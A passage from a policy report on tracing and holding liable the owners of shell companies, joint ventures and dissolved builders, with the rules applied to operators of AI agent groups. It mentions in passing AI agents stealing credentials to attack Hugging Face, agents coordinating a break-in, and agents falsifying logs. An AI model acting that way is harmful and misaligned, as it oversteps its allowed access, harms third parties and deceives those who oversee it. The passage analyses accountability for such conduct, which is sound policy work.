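The United States chose a private register. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021, and reporting began in January 2024. Most companies had to name anyone who owned at least 25 per cent of them or exercised substantial control. The names went to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which could share them with investigators and, under tighter limits, with banks.

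Reporting lasted only 14 months, with interruptions. Courts blocked the requirement in late 2024 and early 2025, and it came fully back into force only on 18 February 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). Less than two weeks later the Treasury said it would not penalise American companies or their owners for failing to report, and an interim rule exempted them in March. A final rule made the exemption permanent on 14 August 2026.

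Randall (2026), in *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn*, puts the share of companies now exempt at 99.9 per cent. Foreign companies that register to do business in the United States must still report their owners, but only those who are not American. A foreign criminal can avoid this by forming an American company, which the experiment showed is easy. FinCEN has also announced that it will delete the information Americans have already supplied.

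Business Times' *Trump Administration Ends Corporate Ownership Reporting Rule, Orders U.S. Records Deleted* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's argument that the change relieves millions of law-abiding owners of a burden without compromising national security. Senator Elizabeth Warren called it a "gift to cartels, criminals and US adversaries". Nobody can settle the dispute from results, because the register never ran long enough, with enough companies in it, to show how many cases it would have solved.

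The rule may not last. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October 2026 to overturn it. They argue that the Treasury repealed a law by rulemaking, according to The Dispute Index's *21 states sue over Treasury rule ending U.S. company ownership reports* (2026). An appeal court ruled in December 2025 that the Act itself was constitutional on its face, and a request for Supreme Court review is pending. In Congress, a House committee voted 26 to 25 in April 2026 to advance a bill that would repeal the Act.

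For now, banks make the main remaining check on who owns American companies. They must still identify the beneficial owners of a company that opens an account, although FinCEN relaxed the rules on repeat checks in February 2026. The United States therefore relies again on the kind of gatekeeper that barely responded to risk in the researchers' test.

### The case against letting everyone look

Even an accurate ownership register can harm the people it lists. On 22 November 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down a rule that required member states to open their ownership registers to any member of the public. The company Sovim and an individual known as WM had challenged Luxembourg's register. WM argued that publication put WM's family at risk of kidnapping and violence.

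The court accepted that fighting money laundering justifies some intrusion. But it held that public access seriously interfered with private life and the protection of personal data, and that it went further than was strictly necessary. Once a stranger has downloaded an owner's details, nobody can control where those details go next. The police already had access, so the question was how much public access added to the fight against money laundering.

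The public can do a lot to help check ownership records, because outsiders notice things that officials have no time to look for, such as a shareholder whose address is listed as heaven. The court recognised that journalists and groups that fight money laundering have a legitimate interest in ownership information, and a 2024 European directive gives them a right of access to it. This compromise protects owners from casual searches, but an ordinary victim may have to prove a legitimate interest before learning whom to sue.

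### Tankers that change owners

Shell companies are especially disposable in the trade in sanctioned oil. Findley and colleagues mention that Iran's government used shells from Germany, Malta and Cyprus to conceal its ownership of tankers. Typically, a separate company owns each ship. If a government sanctions that company, the owner can sell the ship to a new company for a token price, leaving the sanctioned company with no assets.

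Governments have responded by listing the ships themselves. The US Treasury sanctioned 183 vessels, mostly tankers carrying Russian oil, on one day in January 2025. The European Union's list of ships linked to Russia grew from 79 at the end of 2024 to more than 550 by October 2025. Each entry includes the ship's IMO number, a seven-digit identifier that stays with the hull for life, even if the ship's name, flag or owner changes. Owners can replace a company within days, but a replacement tanker costs them tens of millions of dollars.

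These totals count ships, so they do not measure how many companies the owners used or how much oil the sanctions stopped. A listed tanker can keep trading if a port will admit it, an insurer will cover it and a country will give it a flag. In July 2025 the European Union extended its sanctions to the operator of a flag registry that had kept such ships in business. Some crews have begun broadcasting the IMO numbers of ships that no longer exist, which deceives anyone who checks the broadcast number without inspecting the hull.

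### Who could check the operators of AI agents

Several proposals would create registers of AI agents and their operators. If such a register didn't check its entries, it would probably fill with placeholder names like "Mr XXXXXX", and an agent could submit thousands of false entries in an afternoon. Useful checks would have to come from firms that operators need and that could lose something by being careless.

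Three kinds of firm are likely candidates. Cloud providers rent out the servers on which many agents run. Developers that offer a model through their own servers can see which account is using it and cut that account off. Payment firms handle the money, and many must already identify their customers by law.

All three would face the problem in the three-company example. A cloud provider might check its customer carefully, find that company A is properly registered, and still not know who is behind company C. Requiring the name of a human being would help only if the provider also looked for signs of a stand-in, such as one person vouching for hundreds of unrelated accounts.

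Operators could also avoid the gatekeepers. They can download an open-weight model, which its developer has published for anyone to run, and use it on their own machines without dealing with the developer again. They can pay in cryptocurrency, or buy access from a reseller that doesn't check who they are. Agents can also steal credentials, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, so that tracing the account leads to another victim. Operators who avoid the developer may still need another gatekeeper, because open-weight models need powerful hardware, which most people rent.

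The experiment suggests that strict checks at most hosting companies would not be enough. If one company in twelve asked for no documents, an agent could contact all twelve in seconds and rent from that one. Shopping around took the researchers months of correspondence, but it would take an operator almost no time or money. The large providers might then lose only careless or honest customers, unless governments also acted against lax providers, as the European Union did with the flag registry.

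Regulators could find lax cloud providers and developers by copying the researchers' method. They could send inquiries from invented customers, vary how suspicious each one looked, and count how many got an account. FATF spent years grading countries on their laws without learning much about what formation agents did, and the researchers learned more about that from a few thousand emails. A provider that failed such a test would need to face a penalty from an authority it already deals with, since the American agents took no notice when an email mentioned FATF but became warier when it mentioned the IRS.

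Even a good check would be too slow to stop a group that exists for two days. It would help a victim or the police find the operator afterwards, but only if the provider still had the identity documents and account records. If tracing the customer through three companies takes 17 months, a provider that deletes its records after 90 days will have nothing left to compare with the final owner's name.

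## Temporary joint ventures: each member can be made to pay the whole

A chain of shell companies protects a fraudster because only the company at the front owes the debt. By contrast, construction firms that join forces for a single job are usually jointly and severally liable, which means that an outsider with a claim can demand the whole sum from any one member. This matters because their group may own nothing and will end when the job does. The member that pays can then try to recover the others' shares.

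### Legal forms for groups that are meant to end

Spain has a form made for this purpose, the temporary union of companies (*unión temporal de empresas*). Clifford Chance's *Las Uniones Temporales de Empresas* (2019) calls it the most typical form of association in Spanish public contracting. Its rules come from *Ley 18/1982, de 26 de mayo, sobre régimen fiscal de agrupaciones* (1982), a tax law in the official gazette, the BOE:

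- The union is not a legal person.
- It may carry out only one specific job and anything ancillary to it. It lasts as long as the job, up to a maximum of 25 years, or 50 if the members also run a public service.
- A single manager holds powers from every member and must state in each contract that he or she is acting for the union.
- The members sign a public deed that gives their names, nationalities and addresses. The union's own name must include the name of at least one member.
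- The members' liability to outsiders, for anything done for the common benefit, is joint and several and has no limit.

Companies accept these terms partly because the law gives the union tax benefits, including an exemption from transfer tax when it forms and when it dissolves. To qualify, the union must enter a special register at the finance ministry.

The union's lack of legal personality might have let its members escape liability, since a court cannot easily give judgment against something that does not exist in law. In *Personalidad jurídica y capacidad procesal de las uniones temporales de empresas*, the Madrid judge Cabrejas Guijarro (2012) describes how Spain's provincial courts divided over this argument and cites Supreme Court rulings that greatly weaken it. Under these rulings, suing the union amounts to suing the companies in it, and a claimant may name the union, the companies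 or both. The Supreme Court has also held that the members are liable for all debts from the joint work, not only taxes.

German building firms form a similar consortium, the *Arbeitsgemeinschaft*, which is normally a partnership under the Civil Code. In 2001 the Federal Court of Justice held, in a case about one of these consortia, that such a partnership can sue and be sued in its own name. Each member is also liable for the full amount of the partnership's debts, and the members cannot change that liability to outsiders by agreement among themselves.

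In most American states, people who carry on a business together for profit as co-owners are partners, even if they signed no deed, registered nothing and never meant to be partners. Each is liable for the partnership's debts. Courts generally treat joint ventures the same way, and some have extended the reasoning to people who merely held a blockchain group's tokens. Building, a British trade magazine, notes that joint venture agreements usually state that the venture is not a partnership, but in America such a clause gives members little protection against an outsider who never signed it.

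### When a member fails or stops paying

The customer of a joint venture is well protected when one member gets into trouble. If a Spanish company becomes insolvent after its group wins a public contract but before the group signs it, the remaining companies can sign alone if they keep to the price and the deadline and are financially strong enough (Gómez-Acebo & Pombo, *El concurso de una empresa no contagia necesariamente la prohibición para contratar*, 2018).

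A dispute in Florida shows what this protection can cost the other members. Skanska, Granite and Lane formed a venture to rebuild the Interstate 4 highway for $2.3 billion and expected a profit of about $255 million. According to the appeal court's account, reproduced by the law firm Bradley (2026), the venture was more than half a billion dollars in the red after hurricanes, inflation and a labour shortage. Lane proposed abandoning the job, but Skanska thought this too risky because the venture might then owe uncapped damages. Lane accused Skanska of protecting a sister company that was financing the project, sued it, and stopped making the payments the venture agreement required.

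The venture completed the Florida highway in 2022, according to ENR's *Appeals Court Upholds Skanska, Granite Win in ‘I-4 Ultimate’ JV Dispute*, even though one of the three builders had stopped contributing. The trial judge's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2024) found that Lane owed its partners about $80 million. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the award in *The Lane Construction Corporation v. Skanska USA Civil Southeast, Inc* in April 2026, about five years after the litigation began.

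Skanska and Granite were at least pursuing a company that could pay. In *Pardco v. Spinks* (Court of Civil Appeals of Texas, 1992), the joint venture was insolvent, and one partner said it had paid more than its share to settle a bank's claim. That partner sued two other partners for the difference and recovered nothing.

A member that pays a bankrupt partner's share of a debt has to claim it back alongside the partner's other creditors. *Sentencia 1596/2025, de 11 de noviembre de 2025* (2025), a ruling by Spain's Supreme Court, concerned an ordinary shared debt rather than a temporary union, but the same problem arises in both. Two companies, Urbem and Regesta, were jointly and severally liable for a judgment. Urbem paid all of it, about €477,500 with interest and costs, 13 days after Regesta had entered insolvency proceedings. The court held that Urbem's claim for Regesta's half still counted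 as a debt from before the insolvency, so it ranked behind the new debts that an insolvent company pays first. If Regesta's old creditors received 10 cents per euro, Urbem would get back about €24,000 of the €239,000 it was owed.

### How members protect themselves

Members try to settle these risks before they bid. *Joint–Venture Agreements*, a textbook chapter on construction contracts, explains that they usually sign the venture agreement before the contract with the customer, because each may have to cover for a partner that cannot or will not do its part. The agreement sets each member's share of profits and losses and requires members to add cash when the venture needs it. A cautious member also asks for a guarantee from a partner's parent company, or an insurer's bond that pays if the partner defaults.

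A member's ordinary insurance may not cover its partner's faulty work. Construction Executive's *Joint Ventures…What Did I Agree To?* gives the example of company B, which lets its insurance lapse and goes bankrupt after doing faulty work. The customer then claims against B's partner, company A, which did nothing wrong. A has to pay, and its general liability policy probably does not cover the claim. A needed either a policy written for the venture or proof every year that B had renewed its own.

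Companies can also avoid the liability altogether. *Construction and Supplier Joint Ventures*, an article in the *Michigan Bar Journal*, advises companies not to become partners directly, because partners are jointly and severally liable. It suggests that each company set up a shell subsidiary and that the subsidiaries form the partnership. Each subsidiary is then liable for the whole, but none has any money. A single-project company owned by all the parent companies would have much the same effect. A customer can refuse to sign without guarantees from the parent companies, but a pedestrian hit by the venture's crane has no chance to ask for one.

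The members' unlimited liability can also become worthless without anyone planning it. Arimany Serrat, of the University of Vic, points out that the companies in a Spanish temporary union may themselves have been liquidated by the time a claim arises, and limited liability protects their shareholders.

### One loss under two rules

The main alternative is proportionate liability, under which each member pays only its own share. Suppose three equal members cause a loss of €900,000, but one is bankrupt and another cannot be traced.

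| | Joint and several liability | Proportionate liability |
|---|---|---|
| Bankrupt member pays | €0 | €0 |
| Untraceable member pays | €0 | €0 |
| Third member pays | €900,000 | €300,000 |
| Victim is left short by | €0 | €600,000 |

Under joint and several liability, the third member has a right to recover €300,000 from each of the two missing members, but both rights are worthless, so it bears the loss. Under the other rule, the victim bears it. Under either rule, the victim can't recover more than the third member owns, so if that were only €200,000, the victim would get €200,000.

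Joint and several liability also makes the victim's search easier. Suppose instead that all three members could afford the whole €900,000, but that the victim has only a 30 per cent chance of finding and successfully suing each of them, independently of the others. Under proportionate liability, the victim can expect to recover an average of 0.3 × €300,000 from each, or €270,000 in total. Under joint and several liability, the victim needs only one success to recover the full amount. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent, so the victim can expect an average of about €591,000. In Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's formula, the rule raises both the chance of holding someone liable and the assets available to pay.

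This seems unfair to the third member, which may have done its own work perfectly, and claimants have reason to pursue the richest member rather than the most careless one. The usual reply is that the third member chose its partners and stood to share the profit, while the victim had no choice. The member could have read its partners' accounts, asked for guarantees or walked away. A member that may have to pay for its partners' mistakes also has a reason to watch them, and it can do so from inside the project. This reply works well for three builders who spend months negotiating a bid, but it is much weaker when the people sharing the liability never chose each other.

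### When nobody can tell who did the harm

All members of a joint venture are liable for its acts, so someone injured by the venture does not have to prove which member was at fault. Courts have had more trouble with wrongdoers who were not in a joint venture. A claimant must usually show that a particular defendant probably caused the injury, and in three well-known cases the claimants could not do so.

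In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), a Supreme Court of California case, two men hunting quail fired towards a third member of their party, who was in plain view. A pellet hit him in the eye. Both men had been negligent, but the pellet could have come from only one gun, and the evidence did not show whose. The court shifted the burden of proof to the hunters, making each liable for the whole injury unless he could show that his shot had not caused it. Otherwise both might have escaped liability, even though one of them had caused the injury.

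A defendant can be made to pay for the whole injury when every possible culprit is in court and each has acted wrongfully towards the victim. *Summers* met both conditions. Only two men had fired, so each was as likely as not to have fired the pellet that hit the victim's eye, but the one who had not could still be made to pay for the whole injury.

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court relaxed the requirement to sue everyone who might have caused the harm. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell later developed a tumour. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and after so many years neither side could tell whose product her mother had taken. Only five were parties to the appeal, so the company that made it might not have been among them.

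The court let the claim proceed if Sindell sued the makers of a "substantial share" of the DES her mother might have taken. Each maker would then pay damages in proportion to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the DES her mother took. One company had already left the case by showing that it began making DES only after Sindell was born. Sindell said that six or seven firms had made 90 per cent of the drug. If so, those firms would together pay $810,000 of a $900,000 loss. In 1985 the court decided that a single maker with 10 per cent of national sales did not have a substantial share.

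Dividing damages by market share is fair only on average. A company with 20 per cent of sales pays a fifth of every victim's damages, and over thousands of victims this should come close to the harm its own pills did. But in any single case, its pills probably did not harm the person it is paying. Three of the seven judges dissented, partly for this reason.

The third case was an English one, *Fairchild v. Glenhaven* (2002), whose history is set out in the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011). Several workers had developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer nearly always caused by asbestos, after a series of employers had wrongly exposed them to the dust. A few fibres may be enough to start the disease, and doctors could not show which employer's fibres had done so. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that materially increasing a worker's risk of the disease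 was enough to make an employer liable.

Lord Bingham set strict conditions. Each employer had to have breached a duty to protect the worker from this danger, the court had to be able to rule out any cause other than asbestos at work, and the limits of science had to be the reason for the missing proof. In an earlier case, a premature baby went blind after doctors gave him too much oxygen. Four other conditions could also have blinded him, and the House of Lords refused to assume that the oxygen had caused his blindness.

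*Fairchild* left open how much each employer should pay. In *Barker v. Corus UK Ltd* (2006), a majority of the House of Lords decided that each should pay only in proportion to the risk it had created. Lord Hoffmann thought it unfair to make an employer pay full damages when there was only a small chance that it had caused the disease. Many employers had gone out of business in the decades before their workers fell ill, so victims bore the shares of those that were insolvent.

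Parliament restored joint and several liability within months, but only for mesothelioma. In one case, asbestos in the general environment had given a worker a 24 in a million risk of the disease, and Greif's factory had raised it to about 28 in a million. Under the 2006 Act, Greif was liable for all the damages, whereas in proportion to risk it would have owed about 15 per cent.

### Whether AI operators would be partners

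OpenAI ran every agent that attacked Hugging Face, so it could not have blamed a partner. These rules would matter if the agents in a group belonged to different operators, as when a coordinating agent picks specialist agents from other companies partway through a job.

Those operators would rarely have agreed to a common venture as Spanish builders do, with a deed, a manager and a list of members. American partnership law does not require a deed, but it does require a business that the members own together. A specialist agent that charges a fixed fee for searching a database resembles a subcontractor more than a partner, and Clifford Chance notes that a subcontractor on a Spanish public contract is not liable to the public authority. The operator of the coordinating agent might owe the whole loss, while the specialists' operators might owe only for their own mistakes.

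A victim could argue instead that the operators acted in concert. This claim covers people who share a plan to do wrong, even a tacit one, and people who knowingly give substantial help to a wrongdoer. In *Sindell* the court refused to find a common plan among companies that used the same formula and relied on one another's tests. For the same reason, the claim would probably fail against operators whose agents merely run on the same model and use the same communication standard. Agents that divided up a break-in on a shared message board would look far more like conspirators. But their operators might have known nothing about it, and the law is unsettled on whether an agent's knowledge counts as its operator's.

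The operators would also have had little chance to vet each other. An agent can choose a partner in less than a second, and on the open internet it may have no reliable way to learn who runs the other agent. So the reply to the fairness objection, that members choose their partners, largely fails here. It would be stronger if operators could instruct their agents to work only with agents whose operators were identified and insured. An operator that skipped that check would have knowingly taken a risk, much as company A did when it failed to ask about B's insurance.

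Joint and several liability could deter useful cooperation. Suppose 20 agents from different operators work on a job, each for a fee of $2, and the job has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 million of harm. The expected harm is $10, or 50 cents per operator if they share it equally, so the job is worth doing. But if 19 of the operators cannot pay damages, the remaining one faces the full $10 of expected harm for a $2 fee. It will refuse the work, raise its price or insist on better partners. If it refuses, the job may go ahead with 20 operators who cannot pay, which is worse for any victim. The problem would be smaller for low-risk work, such as translating a menu, where the expected harm is close to zero. Lawmakers could therefore limit joint and several liability to dangerous activities, such as hacking systems to test their security or moving other people's money.

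The rule from *Summers* is the most useful of the rules for an unidentified culprit. The California court observed that defendants are usually much better placed than the victim to show who caused the injury. This was hardly true of two hunters firing at once, but it is true of operators, who hold their agents' transcripts. If operators had to clear themselves, an honest operator would have a strong reason to keep complete records, and one that deleted them would be liable for the whole loss. But the victim would first have to bring to court every operator whose agent might have done the harm, and show that each had been careless. With 1,200 operators, some of them anonymous, that would be close to impossible.

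Dividing liability by market share would avoid the need to sue everyone, but it is hard to apply to a single attack. Pills made to one formula are equally dangerous, so sales are a reasonable measure of the harm each maker did. In a group of agents, one may steal a password while another only summarises a document, and dividing liability by the number of agents each operator ran would treat the two as equally harmful. There may also be too few victims for errors in the shares to average out.

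*Fairchild* would be the hardest to extend. Asbestos victims lacked proof because no scientific test could provide it. Victims of an agent group would more often lack proof because somebody failed to keep logs or an agent falsified them. A court may see that as a reason to penalise the operator responsible for the missing or false logs, rather than to make every operator pay.

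## Builders and cartel members that were dissolved before the claim arrived

The members of a joint venture usually outlive it, so a victim still has somebody to sue. But many British property developers set up a separate company for each building and closed it once the work was finished. In Germany and Finland, some companies that had joined illegal cartels (agreements between competitors to fix prices or share out work) ceased to exist before they paid for it. Lawmakers and courts responded by making related companies, or whoever had taken over the business, liable for the debt.

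### One company for each building

Gowling WLG, a law firm, explains that developers commonly set up a company for a single project, gave it very few assets, wound it up after completion and transferred anything left to other companies in the group. The arrangement has honest uses, such as letting a bank lend against one building without worrying about losses on the others. But a flat owner who found a defect years later had almost no prospect of recovering money.

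Owners found many defects only after the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in June 2017, led them to inspect other blocks. By then it was often too late to sue, because the time limit was six years from completion. At Admiralty Quarter, a development of 19 buildings in Portsmouth, the builders finished in March 2009, so the limit would have expired two years before the fire.

The Building Safety Act 2022 extended the time limit for bringing claims to 30 years for those that had arisen before June 2022 and to 15 years for later ones. The High Court noted in *Crest Nicholson Regeneration Limited & Ors v Ardmore Construction Limited* (2026) that politicians debating the bill recognised this would achieve little if the builders had used single-project companies and wound them up. In the formula for expected payment, a longer limit raises p, the chance of holding the wrongdoer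 liable, but A stays at zero if the developer has no assets.

### How a building liability order works

Under section 130 of the *Building Safety Act 2022*, the High Court can make a building liability order, which extends one company's liability for a dangerous building to an associated company. Claimants can then recover money even if the first company has no assets left. The court may make an order if it considers it "just and equitable", and it can make several companies jointly and severally liable.

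The debt must arise under the Defective Premises Act 1972, which requires builders to make homes fit to live in, or from a risk that fire will spread or the structure will fail. Two companies are associated if one controls the other or a third company controls both. Control includes the direct or indirect power to ensure that a company's affairs are run according to one's wishes. The companies can have been associated at any time between the start of the building work and the date of the order, so a parent company can't escape by selling the developer.

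If the original company has already been dissolved, the claimant doesn't have to revive it first. The order can name only companies and similar bodies, so if an individual owns the whole group, it can make that person's companies pay but can't draw on the person's own savings.

Judges have declined to list what makes an order just and equitable. They consider the Act's purpose and everything relevant to the case. This lets them avoid unfair results but makes it harder for companies to predict what they might owe.

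### The first order, against a parent that may have been empty

The first order concerned a block of 14 flats in south London. HKA's *381 Southwark Park Road RTM Company Ltd v Click St Andrews Ltd* describes how Click St Andrews, a single-project company, agreed in 2020 to add three prefabricated penthouses to the roof. The work left the building with inadequate fire protection and beams that could not safely carry the load. Click St Andrews went into liquidation.

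In December 2024 the High Court made the parent of the developer Click St Andrews liable as well, in *381 Southwark Park Road RTM Company Ltd v Click St Andrews Ltd* (2024). The parent, Click Group Holdings, owned the developer through an intermediate company and had guaranteed the developer's performance, and the same man directed both. Mrs Justice Jefford doubted that the parent had any real assets and acknowledged that the order might be "of limited value", but she thought that the developer's finances mattered more than the parent's in deciding whether the order was fair.

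The order also covered less than the flat owners wanted. Most of their personal losses came from water that entered the building in July 2021, during the works. The order did not require the parent to pay for these losses because the leak was unrelated to fire or structural failure. The judge did not set an amount because nobody had yet separated the leak losses from the losses the order covered.

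### Ardmore and liability decided before the trial

The second reported order, in April 2026, involved much more money. Ardmore Construction had designed and built Admiralty Quarter for the developer Crest Nicholson. Ardmore was an established contractor and the main trading company of its group, but the group began reorganising in 2016. One purpose of the 2019 reorganisation was to isolate old liabilities from newer business.

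In 2025 Crest took its claim over the external walls to an adjudicator, who gives a quick decision that binds the parties until a court or arbitrator decides otherwise. The adjudicator found that the claims under the building contract were too old, but that the claim under the Defective Premises Act could succeed. He awarded Crest about £14.9 million, one day after Ardmore Construction had gone into administration, a form of insolvency. The judge accepted that the timing was a coincidence, though exposure to cladding claims had largely driven the decision to enter administration. The man who ultimately controlled the group had signed a document that valued Crest's claim at £1.

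Crest asked for two orders against seven companies associated with Ardmore Construction. The first would make them pay the adjudicator's award. The second would make them liable for anything more that Ardmore Construction was later found to owe, although no trial had yet decided whether it owed anything.

The companies objected that a court could not judge fairness until it knew the size of the debt, who was most to blame and whether they could afford to pay. For most of these unknowns, Mr Justice Constable assumed the worst for the companies and concluded that the order would still be fair. An early answer could also benefit both sides, because Crest would learn whether the lawsuit was worth its cost and the companies would learn whether they had a reason to pay for Ardmore Construction's defence.

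The companies also argued that Ardmore had lost £1.94 million on the project after overheads, while Crest had made a profit. The judge gave this little weight because doing otherwise would let unsuccessful builders avoid the Act when successful ones could not. He did accept that a court may transfer only part of a debt if that would be fairer.

The judge made both orders. In May he refused permission to appeal and gave the companies 14 days to pay the £14.9 million, plus interest at 5 per cent and Crest's costs, according to *Ardmore loses High Court appeal bid to halt £14.9m Crest payout* (Morby, 2026). The companies had asked for more time but offered no evidence from the group's ultimate owner about what he could contribute.

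Winning the order may not be enough to collect the money. *English High Court refuses stay and appeal in landmark building liability order* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, reports that many of the group's companies then went into administration, and that the Ardmore side obtained permission on 9 June to take the case to the Court of Appeal. The firm worries that the orders may weaken the companies expected to pay. If so, residents who find defects later will have to share what is left with the other creditors.

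These cases provide little evidence of how often the remedy works. When the High Court ruled on Ardmore, nearly four years after the Act took effect, it knew of only one earlier reported order. The threat of an order may have led other companies to settle, but such settlements produce no judgment to count.

### Remediation contribution orders

Most of the money that British courts and tribunals have ordered related companies to pay comes under a separate remedy in the same Act, the remediation contribution order. It makes companies connected with a building contribute to its repair costs.

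| | Building liability order | Remediation contribution order |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | High Court | First-tier Tribunal, a specialist and usually faster body |
| Who can apply | Anyone with a suitable claim against the original company | A limited group, including flat owners and the government |
| Must the original company have broken a legal duty? | Yes | No |
| Which associated companies | Those linked by control at any time since the work began | Those linked by control, or by a shared director in the five years before 14 February 2022 |
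| What it covers | The original company's debt, or part of it | The costs of dealing with the defects |

The leading case concerns five blocks in east London built for the 2012 Olympics. The tribunal ordered the developer and Get Living, its owner since 2018, to pay almost £18 million. Oxford Law Blogs' *Triathlon Homes in the Court of Appeal* explains why the Court of Appeal upheld the order even though public money was already paying for the main repairs. The judges regarded the government's fund as a last resort and saw no reason for taxpayers to pay while the developer and its owner could.

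The shared-director rule can apply to dozens of companies at once. The owner of Vista Tower, in Stevenage, applied for an order against the developer and 95 associated companies. The tribunal made an order for £13.26 million against 75 of them according to BCLP's *Building Safety Act* (2026), or 76 according to Oxford Law Blogs. Those it left out included a charity. The companies covered by the order appealed, arguing that each of them had to have some clear link to the defects, and lost.

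In May 2026 the government won its first order of this kind, for about £3.7 million, according to the barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court (2026). A much larger order followed in November, over seven buildings in Manchester. Hodgson (2026), in *Tribunal rules Urban Splash companies liable for £46.5m remediation costs*, gives the award as £46.5 million and reports that the government had spent more than £60 million on the buildings' cladding. Law360's *Developer Ordered To Repay £46M In Fire Safety Test Case* gives the award as almost £46 million.

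The government pursued eleven respondents in the Manchester case, and the tribunal ordered five to pay. *Judgment handed down in one of ‘The Lawyer’s Top 20 Cases’* (Bailey, 2026), published by the chambers of a barrister on the winning side, describes how two parts of an investment fund avoided liability. One made its own investment decisions, so the developer's group did not control it under the tribunal's definition of control as "practical command rather than influence". The other was associated with the developer because they shared a director, but it had no meaningful connection with the buildings. The tribunal decided that making its investors pay would not be just and equitable.

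The reach of these orders is still uncertain. On 19 November 2026, the UK Supreme Court is due to hear an appeal in the Olympic case on whether an order can cover costs that arose before the Act took effect (*Stratford Village Development Partnership and another v Triathlon Homes LLP and another*). The court refused to hear a challenge to the lower courts' view of what is just and equitable. A new government bill would make it easier to recover repair costs from other parties, but lawyers quoted in Law360's *Building Safety Bill Tightens Liability But Delays May Persist* expect some of the main practical causes of delay to remain.

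### How German sausage makers escaped their fines

British claimants usually learned about the defects after the developer had closed, whereas the German sausage makers closed companies that the authorities had already fined. In July 2014 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, fined 21 manufacturers and 33 individuals a total of about €338 million for agreeing price ranges over many years.

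Several companies appealed, so their fines were not yet final. German law imposed a fine on a specific legal person. Since 2013 the authority had been able to pursue a successor that absorbed the offender in a merger or took over its assets when the offender split under company law. It generally could not pursue a company that simply acquired the assets by transfer. A group could therefore move the fined company's factories and brands to a sister company and then let the fined company disappear from the commercial register.

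Two companies in the Zur Mühlen group ceased to exist after a reorganisation of this kind, so the Bundeskartellamt had to drop fines of €128 million against them in October 2016. In June 2017 it dropped another €110 million in fines against three more companies. Altogether, it dropped about 70 per cent of the fines, although the same factories continued to make sausages.

An amendment to Germany's competition law, in force from June 2017, closed what the press had called the "sausage gap". The authority can now fine a parent company that had decisive influence over the offender, a legal successor, or a company that bought the offender's assets and continues its business. The change came too late for the €238 million in fines, because European constitutions generally forbid lawmakers to create or increase a punishment after the offence. The British Act could apply to buildings finished decades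 earlier because it dealt with compensation and repair costs.

### The Finnish asphalt cartel

Asphalt companies in Finland shared out contracts and fixed prices from 1994 to 2002. The country's Supreme Administrative Court fined them more than €82 million in 2009, and the city of Vantaa sued for the amount they had overcharged it for road surfacing. By then, three of the companies no longer existed. Other companies had bought all their shares, taken over their business and dissolved them in voluntary liquidations.

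A district court held the buyers liable, but an appeal court reversed that because, under Finnish law, normally only the legal person that caused a loss had to pay for it. Finland's Supreme Court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union which law applied.

In *Skanska Industrial Solutions* (2019), the Court of Justice ruled that EU law determines who must pay damages for a cartel. The EU's ban on cartels applies to "undertakings", or economic units, which can include several legal persons and can continue when one legal person replaces another. The European Commission had long used this concept to impose fines, and the court held that it applied to damages too. Since the three buyers had taken over the whole business of the dissolved companies, they had also inherited their liability. Otherwise, companies could avoid liability by restructuring or selling their businesses, which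 would weaken both compensation and deterrence.

The court's reasoning depends on somebody having continued the business. But if the company that broke the rules still exists and trades, it normally remains liable, even if it has sold the part of the business involved in the cartel.

### When a buyer inherits a debt

The asphalt ruling is an example of successor liability, which FMCSA also used against trucking companies. It is an exception to the usual rule. Someone who buys a company's shares gets a company that still owes its debts, but someone who buys only its assets generally leaves the debts with the seller. American courts traditionally recognise four exceptions:

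- The buyer agreed to take on the debts, in words or by its conduct.
- The sale was a merger in all but name, for example because the seller's owners received shares in the buyer and the seller then closed.
- The buyer is a mere continuation of the seller, usually with the same owners and directors.
- The parties arranged the sale to escape the debts.

Trucking companies in Florida could evade the third exception by naming a new officer. A few states have a wider rule for dangerous products. In the California Supreme Court case *Ray v. Alad Corp.* (1977), a man had fallen from a defective ladder. Before the accident, the ladder's maker had sold its factory, name and customer lists and dissolved. The buyer had different owners, but it made the same ladders with the same staff and gave customers no sign of the change.

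The California court held the buyer liable because the sale had helped destroy the injured man's claim against the original maker, and because the buyer could spread the cost of accidents across its prices and was profiting from the old company's reputation. Most American states have not adopted this rule. Critics point out that a buyer facing unknown claims may prefer to buy the machines at auction, which would destroy jobs and raise less money for the seller's other creditors.

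### Why innocent buyers and investors may have to pay

All these rules can make someone pay who did nothing wrong. The usual reply is that a buyer can protect itself through the price. Suppose a business is worth €10 million and there is a 10 per cent chance that a hidden €4 million claim will emerge. If the debt follows the business, a well-informed buyer will pay no more than about €9.6 million, so the seller, who caused the problem, bears the expected cost of €400,000. If the debt stays with a dissolved company, the seller receives the full €10 million and the victims bear the loss. A buyer can also make the seller promise to repay any claim, or hold back part of the price for a few years.

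But buyers can only negotiate this discount if they can foresee the risk. A secret cartel is hard to discover before a sale, although a buyer from the same industry may know which questions to ask. Get Living was in a worse position. It took over the Olympic developer in 2018, four years before Parliament created the remediation contribution order, so the price could not have reflected it. The Court of Appeal accepted that the risk had been "quite unforeseeable", but held that someone who buys a company also takes on the risk of its unforeseen liabilities.

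This reply is less convincing than the argument about price, because an unforeseeable cost could not have made anyone more careful. It is about who should bear a loss that someone has to bear. The flat owners had done nothing wrong either, and the developer's owner still held an interest in the buildings. Sawtell, a lawyer cited by Oxford Law Blogs, proposed limiting the orders to companies that materially contributed to the defects or took part in the enterprise that caused them. The Court of Appeal did not adopt that limit.

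The orders move debts between companies, so limited liability still protects the shareholders of the company that finally pays. Judges can also exclude companies with only a nominal connection, as the Manchester tribunal did for the fund. Lord Justice Nugee's example of such a connection was a charity that shared a volunteer director with a landlord.

### What could be the "associated company" of an agent group

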